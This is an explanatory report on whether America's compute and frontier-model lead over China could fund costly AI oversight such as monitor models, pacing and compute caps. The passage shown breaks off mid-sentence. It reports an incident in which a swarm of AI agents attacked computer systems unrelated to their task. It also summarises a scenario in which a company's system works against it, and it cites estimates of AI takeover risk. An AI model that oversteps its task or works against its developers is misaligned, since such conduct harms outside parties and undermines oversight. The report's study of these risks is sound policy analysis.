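# Using a national compute lead to pay for costly AI oversight

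## The argument and what it assumes

Companies that build advanced AI systems also have to supervise them by testing them before release, monitoring them in use, and correcting them when they go wrong. This takes chips, staff and time that could otherwise go into a more capable system. The *oversight cost*, or alignment tax, is the extra compute (computing capacity), staff, time or lost capability that a developer accepts to make an AI system safer or better supervised. Suppose a company runs an AI agent that writes software, and has a second model review each of the agent's actions before it takes effect. If the second model uses one unit of compute for every ten the agent uses, and the company's stock of chips is fixed, the company gets about nine per cent less work out of the agent. It also waits longer for each result and pays people to investigate what the second model flags. Using one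 AI system to check another is a simple form of *scalable oversight*, which covers methods for supervising AI systems on tasks that people cannot easily check unaided.

The usual objection to accepting the burden of oversight is that if a careful country does so and a careless one does not, the careless one will build the most powerful systems first. The world would then face the danger anyway, and the careful country would have lost its position as well. In the United States, the objection is usually about China. On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, called on the industry to slow down. President Trump answered the next day that the United States was leading China and that he wanted to keep it that way, because "whoever wins AI wins" (Superville and Tang, 2026, *Trump downplays the need to check AI development*). He added that winning would itself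 help with the risks.

The reply starts from the same fact Trump cited. A country that is far enough ahead can give up some of its lead for oversight and still be ahead.

### Measuring a lead and spending it

People measure a lead in AI by computing capacity or by time. The *compute lead* is the ratio between the AI computing capacity of two countries or two companies. The *frontier gap* is the number of months by which the best Chinese models trail US models of equal capability. Measuring the gap requires a way to tell when two models are equally capable, such as the *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, a single scale of model capability that the research group Epoch AI builds by combining many benchmarks, or standard tests.

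Neither unit converts directly into the other, because better algorithms get more out of the same chips. *Effective compute* is training compute adjusted for algorithmic efficiency, so doubling efficiency counts as doubling compute. A company with a third of its rival's training compute but algorithms three times as efficient has the same effective compute. A follower can also catch up by *distillation*, training a model on a stronger model's outputs to copy part of its ability. A leader may pull away through *recursive self-improvement*, in which AI systems speed up the research that produces their successors.

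A leader can use its lead to take particular precautions, like the second model above, or to go more slowly. *Pacing* means deliberately running frontier AI research and development below its maximum speed while continuing to deploy existing models. It slows *capabilities R&D*, the research, experiments and training runs that make models more capable, as opposed to serving customers or safety work. One way to do this is a *compute cap*, a limit on the share of a company's compute that may go to capabilities R&D. In August 2026 the forecasting group AI Futures Project sketched a severe cap in *How to pace the US frontier*. Companies might have to spend at least 70 per cent of their compute on outside customers and 25 per cent on safety research that they publish, which leaves 5 per cent for everything else. Another way is a *waiting period*, a set time when a new frontier model may not be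 used to help build its successors. Amodei (2026) suggested 60 to 90 days to begin with in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*.

### Six premises

Whoever argues that a lead can pay for oversight relies on six claims:

1. The leading country has a lead of known size.
2. Oversight has a cost in the same unit as the lead.
3. The cost is smaller than the lead less a *reserve*, the part of the frontier gap that a country keeps unspent against measurement error and surprises.
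4. The lead does not vanish while the leader is using it.
5. Someone is able to use it.
6. The time or compute gained really improves safety.

The first three can be expressed as an inequality. Let L be the frontier gap, R the reserve and C the delay caused by oversight, all in months. The leader can accept the delay if C < L − R. With a hypothetical gap of eight months and a reserve of three, the leader could accept a delay of two months but not a year.

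The fourth premise is needed because L can change. A leader that slows down gives its followers weaker models to distil and fewer new algorithms to copy, which may slow them too. It also gives them time to build chips or steal a finished model, and a theft could close the gap in a day. The fifth is needed because the chips and models behind a country's lead belong to competing companies rather than to the country itself. *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* (Garekar, 2026) reports that David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, told Amodei that a company worried about its own models could slow down without anyone's permission. Amodei held that voluntary action by a single company would not be enough.

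The next sections test these premises one at a time, except for the sixth, which comes up below.

### Where the idea comes from

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made an influential early version of this argument in 2024. *The Free World Must Prevail*, a chapter of his essay series *Situational Awareness*, mainly argues for beating China to superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people at nearly everything. But Aschenbrenner also saw a healthy lead as a margin for safety, parts of which the United States could "cash in" when it needed to. It might delay by six months during the "intelligence explosion", the burst of progress he expected once AI systems did the work of AI researchers. Or it might move a large fraction of its compute to alignment research, which aims to get AI systems to pursue the goals their developers intend. He thought a two-year lead would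 leave room for this, but that with a two-month lead the United States would almost certainly race ahead with no margin for safety.

He had little hope of a treaty to slow both the United States and China, because either country could secretly break out of it and would gain enormously by doing so. He expected the United States to offer China terms only once it was clear who would win.

This position is in tension with Aschenbrenner's view that a lead of only months could plausibly be militarily decisive. If so, each month spent on safety gives up a month of decisive advantage, and a prudent government would keep a large reserve of lead time. A two-year lead might be long enough for both the delay and the reserve, but a government with a lead of six or eight months could easily need to keep all of it in reserve.

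Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues (2025) present the choice in *AI 2027*, a month-by-month scenario they offered as a forecast, not a recommendation. A fictional American company, OpenBrain, finds signs that its newest system is working against it. Its safety team wants to shelve the system, go back to the previous one and design a more transparent successor, even if it is less capable. Opponents reply that the evidence is circumstantial, that the Chinese project is two months behind, and that a slowdown would sacrifice America's lead. The story then splits into a "race" ending and a "slowdown" ending.

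In the slowdown ending, as TBPN Digest (2025) summarised it, the United States centralises its compute and brings outside oversight into the company. Outside researchers join the alignment work, and the company switches to designs that keep a readable record of the AI's reasoning, so people can catch misalignment as it emerges. The AI Futures Project, which published the scenario, has since cited this ending as an example of using the Defense Production Act, which lets the president direct private industry, to intervene in the supply of compute. A two-month gap would hardly have been enough for all this. The fictional government draws instead on chips that had been scattered among OpenBrain's competitors, so the country's compute lead matters more in the story than its frontier gap.

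### A weak version and a strong version

Two later essays apply the argument to the present, but they defend different claims. Scott Alexander, who had helped write *AI 2027*, published the first, *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, on his blog Astral Codex Ten in November 2025. It discusses the safety bills then under consideration, chiefly California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act. These would require the largest developers to publish their safety policies and the rules they set for their models, protect whistleblowers, and test whether a model could help cause mass casualties. Alexander estimated the burden at one or two per cent of the cost of a training run and compared it with a tenfold American lead in compute. He was defending the weak version of the argument, that current safety rules cost too little to affect the race.

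Alexander went further and doubted that safety rules would hurt the United States in the race at all. Rules that make developers guard their models also keep out Chinese spies, and tracking chips for safety reasons would make smuggling harder. A modest rule now might also prevent a much stricter one after a disaster. He thought export controls on chips mattered far more to the balance between the two countries than any proposed safety rule. He conceded that future rules might slow American AI substantially, and that the worry about China would then be relevant, especially if China had solved its chip shortage by then.

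The strong version of the argument is that the compute lead allows a real slowdown. Parrack (2026) defended it in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, published by the research organisation Forethought on 29 October 2026. The paper concluded that pacing "looks affordable for the US", because the real American advantage is a compute lead of about nine to one, not a few months' lead in research. The US could therefore give up some of its lead at the frontier and still do research quickly, or failing that, run many more AI systems than China. Parrack also questioned whether pacing would slow development much, since failed training runs, forced pauses and a cancelled release had already set OpenAI back by weeks to months. A steadier pace might avoid some of those delays.

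The evidence for one version does not carry over to the other. If an evaluation adds 1 per cent to the price of a training run, it hardly matters whether the true compute lead is five to one or fifteen to one, or whether the frontier gap is four months or eight. Almost any lead covers it, and a developer can pay without waiting for anyone else. A cap that leaves 5 per cent of compute for capabilities R&D could use up the whole gap, so the size of the gap matters, and so does what China does in the meantime and whether all the American companies comply. Evidence that SB 53 costs developers little does not show that the lead would survive a year's slowdown. If the lead would not survive one, that would still be no argument against testing models for dangerous abilities.

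The strong version also depends much more on how compute converts into time. Alexander equated a tenfold compute lead with one to two years. *Why America Wins*, AI Futures Project's companion piece to *AI 2027*, equates a fivefold lead with only three to six months, because American chips are spread over many companies while China pools its own in the scenario. This difference does not matter for a rule that costs one per cent, but it could decide whether the argument holds for a slowdown.

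### What extra time would achieve

A slowdown is worthwhile only if developers can use the extra time. Parrack assumed that it would improve safety and asked only what would be given up in exchange. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) argues for the safety benefit directly. When a group of researchers and executives called for a pause in 2023, Amodei thought the idea made little sense. The models of that time could not act coherently in the world or deceive people to a significant degree, so studying them for alignment was like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Current models can do both, and developers can learn a great deal from them about how training goes wrong. In his view, an extra year or two of alignment work before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong. He also held that a coordinated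 slowdown was possible without the United States losing its lead.

Amodei had two reasons for urgency. AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer of 2026, mainly because AI systems were helping to build their successors. And in an incident that year, a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked computer systems unrelated to their task, including those of the AI company Hugging Face. He feared that a more capable swarm, just as badly aligned, might be able to take over the internet within six to twelve months. In his second essay, in November, he rejected stopping or pausing AI development outright, and wrote that the right choices could make the risks "very small".

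The AI Futures Project replied within a day or so. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, argued that getting the risk very low would take many years of slowdown, and that the American lead over China is far shorter than that. He and his colleagues do not believe that researchers are a year or two away from knowing, with high confidence, how to align a superintelligent system, even if AI does much of the research. They would pause AI R&D as soon as possible and try very hard to negotiate an international slowdown. They would have the United States resume only if China seemed determined to race regardless, and then as slowly as it could without losing. In the plan they prefer, set out in AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, humanity delays superintelligence until 2040.

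The two sides are closer on the value of a single year than this exchange suggests. In August the AI Futures Project had estimated that if the United States halted, China would take about a year to catch up, and that a year used wisely would cut the risk substantially. As an illustrative guess, it put the chance of an irreversible AI takeover at 75 per cent at full speed and about 40 per cent under a well-run American slowdown that kept the country ahead of China. That would be a great reduction, as Amodei's first essay promised, but the remaining risk would be far from "very small". The two sides differ over how hard alignment is, and no experiment has settled that.

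The timing of the extra months also matters. The AI Futures Project pointed out that a fixed compute cap adds most of its time while models are still fairly weak. Extra time is more useful later, when the danger is greater and the models can help with alignment research. Amodei's contrast between 2023 and 2026 rests on much the same idea. This favours saving the lead for later, though a government that waits may change its mind, or the dangerous systems may arrive before it acts. Members of the AI Futures Project agree that aggressive pacing should begin at about the point where AI can fully automate coding, but they disagree about whether it should begin today.

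If Amodei is right, a lead of about a year could cover a good part of what safety requires. If Lifland is right, that year would meaningfully reduce risk and give some time to negotiate with China, but the remaining years needed for safety would have to come from an agreement.

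## How large the US compute lead is

Published estimates of the American compute lead over China range from about 3:1 to 31:1, mostly because they measure different things. Some estimates count chips, while others measure the chips' total computing power. They may cover everything installed so far or only a single year's additions. They also differ on whether China's total includes smuggled chips and chips that Chinese companies rent abroad.

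### From chips to computing power

The simplest way to measure the lead is to count *accelerators*, the specialised chips that train and run AI systems. In *Securing the AGI Laurel*, Barath Harithas of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, projected that by the end of 2025 the United States would have 14.3 million accelerators and China 4.6 million, a lead of about three to one. China's total includes about 2.7 million chips that Nvidia, the leading American chip designer, modified for the Chinese market, and 1.9 million from Huawei, China's leading designer.

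This method counts weak and strong chips equally. Harithas noted that the gap in computing power would be wider, because American chips perform better. Analysts correct for this by converting every chip into *H100-equivalents*. The H100 is an Nvidia chip that began shipping in 2022. A chip's value in H100-equivalents is its peak number of operations per second divided by the H100's, at the same numerical precision. According to ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, an H20, which Nvidia developed for China after the United States tightened its rules in October 2023, is worth about 0.15. Huawei's Ascend 910C is worth about 0.77. Epoch AI's *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) puts Nvidia's recent B200 and B300 at about 2.5.

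Converting chip counts to H100-equivalents changes the estimated lead a great deal. If each of Harithas's groups of Chinese chips had the same mix of models as the matching group in ChinaTalk's count, his 4.6 million chips would equal about 1.9 million H100-equivalents, or 0.4 per chip. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* puts the holdings of the main US cloud companies at about 16 million H100-equivalents. The US lead would then be eight or nine to one instead of three to one, though the underlying chips are much the same.

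H100-equivalents are also an imperfect measure because they count only a chip's theoretical arithmetic speed. The H20 is slow at arithmetic but has high memory bandwidth, the rate at which a chip reads its memory, and ChinaTalk judged it arguably more powerful than an H100 for running finished models. Some of Huawei's newest chips have a similar profile. According to Epoch AI, Nvidia's B300 has nearly seven times the peak arithmetic speed of Huawei's Ascend 950DT but only twice the memory bandwidth. An AI monitor that checks another system's work is a finished model, so H100-equivalents may understate China's ability to run such monitors. However, Huawei's software is far less mature than Nvidia's, so its chips probably achieve a smaller share of their peak performance in practice.

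Totals in raw operations per second can mislead even more. Harithas also compared the H100s that five American labs would hold at the end of 2024 with a Chinese state computing network's 2025 target of 300 exaflops, and got a US lead of roughly thirty to one. He counted each H100 as 4 petaflops (a petaflop is a million billion operations per second, and an exaflop is 1,000 petaflops). At that rate, 1.9 million H100-equivalents would amount to about 7,500 exaflops, so the network's target is a poor measure of how much compute China has.

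### Smuggled and rented chips

Harithas left out smuggled chips and chips that Chinese companies use in foreign data centres. ChinaTalk tried to count both.

| Source of China's compute | Median estimate, in H100-equivalents | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| Legal imports | 460,000 | 395,000 to 570,000 |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 193,500 to 1,345,000 |
| Chinese-made chips | 904,000 | 560,000 to 1,100,000 |
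| Remote access to chips abroad | 1,026,000 | 600,000 to 1,800,000 |
| Total | 2.8 million | 1.8 to 4.8 million |

The estimates for imports and Chinese-made chips rest largely on company reports and are the most reliable. ChinaTalk estimated smuggling in 2025 and remote access by running thousands of simulations, each with randomly chosen values for the uncertain inputs. The smuggling estimate is fragile. A single news story, about a plot by executives of the server maker Supermicro to sell $2.6 billion of Nvidia chips to China, raised the median for 2025 from 240,000 H100-equivalents to 312,000.

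A second ChinaTalk writer independently estimated how much compute China would need to train and serve its models, and also arrived at about 2.8 million. The agreement supports the rough scale, but ChinaTalk claimed confidence only to within an order of magnitude.

Rented chips make the biggest difference to the ratio. Without them, China has about 1.8 million H100-equivalents against the US cloud companies' 16 million, a ratio of about nine to one. With them, the lead falls to between five and six to one, and slightly further if the rented chips belong to American companies, which can't use those chips while they are rented out. Nobody outside the cloud companies knows how much Chinese firms rent. ChinaTalk asked the four major American providers what share of their compute serves Chinese firms, and none would say. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* gives a range of 670,000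 to 9 million H100-equivalents. The public data can't rule out the upper bound, at which Chinese companies would command more compute than American ones, but no one presents it as likely.

The delay in sending data over long distances seems unlikely to matter much if Chinese labs use the rented chips for large training runs, since the heaviest traffic during training is between chips in the same data centre. ChinaTalk doubted that the labs could use the chips this way because of the delay, but a reader replied that it should hardly matter and that rules against sending Chinese users' data abroad were a likelier obstacle. China could more easily lose the rented chips in a confrontation, however, because the United States can cut off access to a data centre in Malaysia far more easily than it can recover a chip from Inner Mongolia. In a confrontation, the US lead would therefore be closer to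 nine to one than to five to one.

### Installed stock and yearly additions

All these figures are for chips already installed. The Institute for Progress, another Washington think tank, projected how much compute each country would add during 2026. It put the American advantage at 31 to 1 without smuggling, 10 to 1 with smuggling, and about 2 to 1 or less if the United States exported chips liberally.

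The projection depends heavily on how well export controls are enforced. Suppose the United States adds 31 units of compute and China adds one. For smuggling to reduce that ratio to ten to one, China would have to add 3.1 units, about two thirds of them smuggled. At two to one, China would add more than 15 units, almost all of them smuggled American compute. The highest published figure therefore applies only if export controls work perfectly, which they do not.

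Comparing the two leading chip designers gives a similar result. Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce 1.5 million chips in 2026, equivalent to 880,000 H100s, and Nvidia to produce 5.9 million, equivalent to 23 million H100s. Nvidia's total computing power would be about 26 times Huawei's, because it would make about four times as many chips and its average chip would be roughly seven times as powerful. The comparison leaves out chips from Google, Amazon and Huawei's Chinese competitors, and Nvidia also sells to buyers outside the US.

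New chips change the ratio of US to Chinese compute only gradually. If the US starts with 16 million H100-equivalents and China with 1.8 million, the US lead is about nine to one. If American companies then get three quarters of Nvidia's 2026 output, and China gets all of Huawei's plus as much smuggled compute as in 2025, the US adds more than 14 times as much compute as China, but its lead in installed compute rises only to about eleven to one. Even so, the additions are so large that any count goes out of date quickly. Nvidia's expected output for 2026 alone exceeds the 20 million H100-equivalents that the whole world had bought from 2022 until *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* appeared.

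The remaining estimates are broad national totals. AI Futures Project estimated that the United States had about 75 per cent of the world's advanced chips in 2024 and China 15 per cent. China's share includes Huawei chips made by TSMC, the Taiwanese company that also manufactures Nvidia's chips. Scott Alexander, in Astral Codex Ten, put the US lead at tenfold, based on the total operations per second available to each country. Dan Wang, in his November 2026 Freedom Frequency essay *America and China*, estimated that the United States had roughly seven times China's compute capacity.

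| Estimate | Date or period | What it compares | US to China |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project | 2024 | Shares of the world's advanced chips | 5 to 1 |
| CSIS | End of 2025 | Number of accelerators, without smuggled or rented chips | 3 to 1 |
| Astral Codex Ten | November 2025 | Total operations per second | 10 to 1 |
| ChinaTalk's Chinese total against 16 million for US cloud companies | Smuggling counted through 2025 | H100-equivalents, with smuggled chips | 9 to 1 without rentals, 5 or 6 to 1 with them |
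| Parrack | October 2026 | National AI compute | 9 to 1 |
| Freedom Frequency | November 2026 | National compute capacity | 7 to 1 |
| Institute for Progress | Additions in 2026 | Compute added, under different export rules | 31, 10, or at most about 2 to 1 |
| Epoch AI | Output in 2026 | Nvidia against Huawei, in H100-equivalents | 26 to 1 |

Whether the United States has enough compute for oversight now depends on the ratio of US to Chinese installed compute, measured in H100-equivalents, because the installed chips have to do both the research and the checking. The best estimates of that ratio are between five and nine to one. ChinaTalk's wide range for the Chinese total is consistent with anything from about three to nine to one. If a slowdown lasts for years, the ratio of newly added compute becomes more important, because most of the chips in use by then will be ones that neither country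 has today.

### From countries to companies

No American lab has the whole country's compute. Parrack put the advantage of one leading American lab over a Chinese counterpart at about 3.5 to one, much less than the nine to one between the countries. Both figures can be true if the Chinese lab holds a larger share of its country's chips. Let N be the national ratio, a the American lab's share of American compute, and b the Chinese lab's share of Chinese compute. Then:

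lab ratio = N × a / b

With N at 9, a lab ratio of 3.5 requires b to be about 2.6 times a. For example, the American lab might have 15 per cent of American compute and the Chinese lab 39 per cent of China's. These shares are illustrative, but the American share is probably smaller, because OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and xAI have all been building up large fleets of chips at once.

China could narrow the lead by concentrating its chips. If it gave all of them to a single lab, b in the formula would be 1, and an American lab with 15 per cent of its country's compute would have a lead of only 1.35 to one. An American lab with less than a ninth of the country's compute would be behind. Harithas concluded from this kind of reasoning that the right measure is whether China can gather enough chips for one lab to match the Americans, not national totals. He thought China could already build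 clusters as large as the biggest American ones of the time, about 100,000 chips, and could possibly keep up as American clusters grew to 300,000 or 500,000. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) makes the compatible point that export controls affect a country's whole AI industry more than they affect any single training run.

Concentrating all of China's chips in one favoured lab would take them away from everyone else, though. Chinese customers already want more chips than Huawei can make, and Shilov (2026), in *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply*, reported that the company had put off selling its AI chips abroad for that reason. China's stock is also a mixture of Huawei chips, weakened Nvidia chips, smuggled chips and chips rented in other countries, and engineers cannot easily combine all of these in one training run.

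Satellite images suggest that China has not yet concentrated its chips on anything like the American scale. Cottier and Bye studied Huawei's campus at Horinger in Inner Mongolia, one of the largest AI data centres in China. They counted and measured the cooling units on four buildings, calculated how much heat the units could remove, and estimated that the buildings had 286 megawatts of power for computing equipment. They then used Huawei's sales records over time to estimate that the three buildings already in operation held about 105,000 Ascend 910Cs and 8,000 older 910Bs. Together, these chips are equivalent to 81,000 H100s, with a 90 per cent range of 36,000 to 141,000. The world's largest data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, has about 14 times as much computing power.

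Horinger has the 100,000 chips that Harithas thought China could assemble, but by November 2026 the largest American site had far more. Cottier and Bye expect Horinger to stay far behind Colossus until at least 2028. They found only two other Chinese sites likely to match or slightly exceed Horinger. Their search could have missed a hidden site, and Harithas warned that China might disguise large clusters inside industrial sites such as aluminium smelters, where heavy electricity use would conceal them.

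The ratio between the largest known sites is higher than the national ratio, while the ratio between labs is lower. A single company can draw on many sites, so the lab ratio better indicates which country's researchers will reach a new capability first. Parrack estimated that 3.5 times the compute might make research less than twice as fast. The national ratio is more useful for estimating how many AI systems each country can run.

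### Where the ratio is heading

Epoch AI's estimates imply that Huawei's 2026 output will have less than 4 per cent of the computing power of Nvidia's, and no more than 6 per cent even at the extremes of Epoch AI's range. The gap in the number of chips is smaller and is narrowing. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei made 800,000 chips in 2025, when Nvidia sold 4.5 million, and expects 1.5 million against 5.9 million in 2026. That would reduce Nvidia's lead in units from 5.6 to 3.9 times.

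*China's AI Chip Deficit*, from the Council on Foreign Relations, projects that Huawei's share will fall from 5 per cent in 2025 to 4 per cent in 2026 and 2 per cent in 2027. The projection was meant to be generous to Huawei. It assumed production of 800,000 chips in 2025 (double the highest public estimate), two million in 2026 and four million in 2027. Epoch AI's later estimate for 2025 was also 800,000. Forecasters had badly underestimated Huawei's production, but correcting the error barely changes the conclusion because Huawei's weaker chips add so little computing power.

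The immediate obstacle is high-bandwidth memory, stacks of memory chips that sit beside the processor and feed it data. Chinese companies make little of it, so Huawei has relied on foreign memory that it stockpiled or smuggled. Epoch AI's model projects that the stockpile will run out during 2026. Half of Huawei's chips this year use a slower kind of memory instead. If Huawei had only Chinese-made high-bandwidth memory, its output could stay at around 1 per cent of Nvidia's through 2028. Epoch AI expects that in 2028 Nvidia will have about 11 times as much usable memory as Huawei and get about nine times as much computing from each gigabyte, a combined advantage of roughly a hundredfold. Even if Huawei smuggled in ten times as much memory as its entire domestic supply, its output would reach only about 11 per cent of Nvidia's.

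Even with more memory, Huawei would still be limited by the chips themselves. American controls keep the most advanced manufacturing machines out of China, so Huawei's manufacturer, SMIC, fits only about half as many transistors into a given area as TSMC. Epoch AI expects Huawei's chips to remain three to four years behind Nvidia's until at least 2030. In *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, Somala and Bye (2026) also thought Huawei was unlikely to catch up, despite large improvements.

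China could gain more compute from a change in American policy than from anything Huawei plans to build this decade. The Institute for Progress (IFP) projections show the scale of the effect, and CFR warned that looser controls on the H200, a stronger relative of the H100, could significantly erode the American advantage. Sales of weaker chips can matter too. IFP's *The H20 Problem* objected to Chinese orders for 1.3 million H20s, which would have more than doubled China's stock of that chip. By ChinaTalk's conversion, those orders equal only about 195,000 H100s, but this understates their value because the H20 is good at running finished models.

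Controls have recently tightened. Downing (2026) reported in November 2026, in *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China*, that Nvidia had set its overseas cloud partners a quota of 51 per cent non-Chinese customers. The black-market price of a rack of B300 chips had climbed to $2.8 million, which suggests that smugglers cannot keep up with demand. American rules bar the sale of B300s to China, but Liu's *Nvidia’s Powerful B300 Chips Spotted on Chinese State-Owned Network* reports that the security firm Lava found 32 of them on systems linked to the network of state-owned China Telecom. So few chips hardly affect the national total, but they show that the newest models are getting past the controls.

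The change to rentals may matter most. Hart (2026) reported in *Huawei Ascend 910C Closes Gap With Nvidia H100* that US Commerce Department rules which took effect in November 2026 extend the chip controls to remote access to offshore data centres. The same rules limit Chinese designers to TSMC's older manufacturing processes, at 16 nanometres and above. Hart's short article on a small news site is weak evidence for such a large change, and remote access is hard to police. If the rules ended these rentals completely, China would lose more than a third of the compute in ChinaTalk's estimate, and the US lead would return from five or six to one to about nine to one.

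## How many months Chinese models trail, and whether the gap is closing

The American lead in models is much smaller than the lead in chips. Anthropic says that democracies have a substantial compute lead, but that Chinese labs are "not far behind" in the intelligence of their models. Most careful estimates from 2026 put the frontier gap at four to nine months. Some widely reported comparisons show the two countries almost level, but they usually give the gap as a percentage, which is hard to convert into months.

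### From scores to months

To express a difference in ability as time, researchers first score models on a common scale, such as the ECI. They then find the date when an American model first reached the Chinese model's score. The gap is the time since that date.

One example is Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI announced on 16 July 2026. Epoch AI gives it an ECI score of 157.3. The US frontier had passed that level 4.4 months earlier, on 5 March, when OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Pro reached 158.6. No American model scored exactly 157.3, and the gap is 5.3 months if counted from OpenAI's GPT-5.3 Codex, which scored slightly lower than Kimi K3, at 156.2, on 5 February.

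The other method divides the difference in scores by the frontier's usual rate of progress:

gap in months = 12 × (difference in scores) / (frontier's gain per year)

Since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first models trained to reason at length before answering, the best ECI score has risen by about 14 points a year. The top American model on the index in July 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, scored 162.5, about 5.2 points more than Kimi K3. At 14 points a year, that lead equals 4.4 months of progress, the same result as the first method.

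The two methods agree less well on the gap between the best closed models and the best *open-weight* models, whose developers publish the trained parameters for anyone to download. Epoch AI found that the open models were 8 points behind on average between January and May 2026, and its matching method put this gap at four months. At 14 points a year, 8 points is about seven months. OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which are also about 8 points apart, were released eight and a half months apart.

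Much of the disagreement comes from how Epoch AI handles uncertainty. It re-estimated the index many times from random resamples of the benchmark results, and treated an open model as level with an older leader if it came out ahead in at least 5 per cent of these re-estimates. A model that is probably a little worse can therefore count as having caught up. When Epoch AI required the open model's central score to be higher, the gap grew from four months to six. The remaining month or so of disagreement probably arises because the frontier rises in steps, so a follower that matches an old leader gets credit for the whole period until the next leader appears.

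The four-month figure measures how recently the closed frontier might plausibly have been no better than the best open model, while the seven-month figure measures how long the frontier usually takes to gain 8 points. Either can reasonably be called the gap, but a reader who sees only the number of months cannot tell which is meant.

The four-month figure is also only indirect evidence about China, because open-weight models and Chinese models are overlapping but different groups. Nearly all the leading Chinese models are open-weight, and Epoch AI found that the gap between the countries closely resembles the gap between open and closed models. But OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b is an American open-weight model, and the Chinese company Alibaba offers its Qwen3-Max model only through its own servers.

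All these gaps are backward-looking: they measure how long ago the leader was at the follower's present level. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026), a blog post written just after Kimi K3's launch, distinguishes them from the forward-looking gap, the time the follower will need to reach the leader's present level. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, a powerful model, in April 2026, and the post projected that Chinese models would match it in March 2027. That is a forward-looking gap of 11 months, with a range of roughly nine to 14. The 11-month estimate may be somewhat too long, because the projection used an early estimate of Kimi K3's ECI score that was almost two points below Epoch AI's later one.

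The forward-looking gap is closer to the time a country would have if it stopped completely. But estimating it requires forecasting the follower's progress, so nearly all published estimates are backward-looking.

### Estimates in months

Epoch AI has the longest record of the gap. For each day since 2023, it measured how long ago the leading American model had been at most one ECI point better than that day's best Chinese model. The gap averaged seven months and ranged from four to 14. It was longest at the beginning of the period, because no Chinese model surpassed GPT-4, released in March 2023, until May 2024. The newest models in the comparison are from December 2025, so the average doesn't reflect any changes in 2026.

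The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) estimated that DeepSeek V4 Pro, the flagship model of the Chinese company DeepSeek, lagged the American frontier by about eight months. The model came out close to GPT-5, which was then about eight months old. CAISI tested DeepSeek's model on nine benchmarks and placed it on a scale built from the results of 35 models on 16 benchmarks. The scale gives equal weight to cyber skills, software engineering, natural science, abstract reasoning and mathematics. It uses a statistical method from exam marking, in which the difference between a model's ability and a task's difficulty determines the model's chance of success.

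Epoch AI's scores give almost the same lag for DeepSeek V4 Pro, 8.5 months, but they rank another Chinese model, Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, above it. Kimi K2.6 came out four days earlier and trailed the US frontier by only five months. CAISI described DeepSeek V4 Pro as the most capable Chinese model it had evaluated, so a model it had not evaluated could be better. Part of the difference between five months and eight may therefore come from the choice of model rather than the method.

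CAISI's next assessment suggests a shorter lag. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found that GLM-5.2, which the Beijing company Z.ai released in June, had overall capabilities similar to those of GPT-5.2, released in December 2025. CAISI did not give a lag in months, but the two releases were six months apart. In July, CAISI and its British counterpart, the UK AI Security Institute, tested Kimi K3 only on cyber skills and gave no overall figure in months.

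The blog post by scaling01 put Kimi K3 4.4 to 5.3 months behind on the ECI, the same range as in the worked example above, and about six months behind when it compared trend lines for the two countries instead of individual models. Kimi K3 was only 1.2 to 1.6 months behind on the index of Artificial Analysis, a company that tests and ranks models. More than half of that index's weight goes to agent tasks and short coding problems, in which Kimi K3 is strong. The post therefore treats the index as a measure of everyday usefulness and prefers the ECI for general ability.

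The other published figures are less precise. Kyle Chan told a congressional committee in written testimony that Chinese models lagged by "several months or more". In November 2026, Amodei said the gap was rarely more than six to 12 months. Later that month, Ahmed (2026) wrote in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that Chinese models might fall up to nine months behind, which was a possibility rather than a measured gap.

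| Source | Date | Basis | Gap in months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | 2023 to late 2025 | Daily matching on the ECI | 7 on average, from 4 to 14 |
| CAISI | May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro on nine benchmarks | About 8 |
| CAISI | July 2026 | GLM-5.2 and the most similar US model | About 6, from their release dates |
| scaling01 | July 2026 | Kimi K3 on the ECI | 4.4 to 5.3 |
| scaling01 | July 2026 | Kimi K3 on the Artificial Analysis index | 1.2 to 1.6 |
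| Amodei | November 2026 | General judgement | Rarely more than 6 to 12 |
| Ahmed | November 2026 | Possible future gap | Up to 9 |

### Why a gap of 3 per cent can mean several months

The race looks much closer when the gap is estimated in percentages. Stanford University's AI Index put the American lead at 2.7 per cent in March 2026. Bloomberg Intelligence put it at 6 per cent in June, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026). That was down from 9 per cent in May and an average of 10 to 15 per cent over the previous year. In October, China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) reported a gap of around 3 per cent, the lowest on record.

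These figures are compatible with a lag of several months. On the ECI, for instance, Kimi K3 scores only 3.2 per cent lower than Claude Fable 5 but trails it by 4.4 months. The percentage has little meaning because the ECI's zero point is arbitrary. If Epoch AI subtracted 100 from every score, the models' ranks, the distances between them and the 4.4-month lag would all stay the same, but Kimi K3's score would be 8 per cent lower than Claude Fable 5's.

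A score based on the share of correct answers has a true zero, but it also has a ceiling, which can hide differences between strong models. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 96 or 97 per cent on each of the three sets of competition mathematics problems CAISI gave it, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored between 96 and 100 per cent. The two models are almost equal on these tests, but across all its benchmarks CAISI estimated DeepSeek V4 Pro's ability at 800 and GPT-5.5's at 1260.

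The formula behind these ability scores shows how both results can be right. The probability that a model solves a task is:

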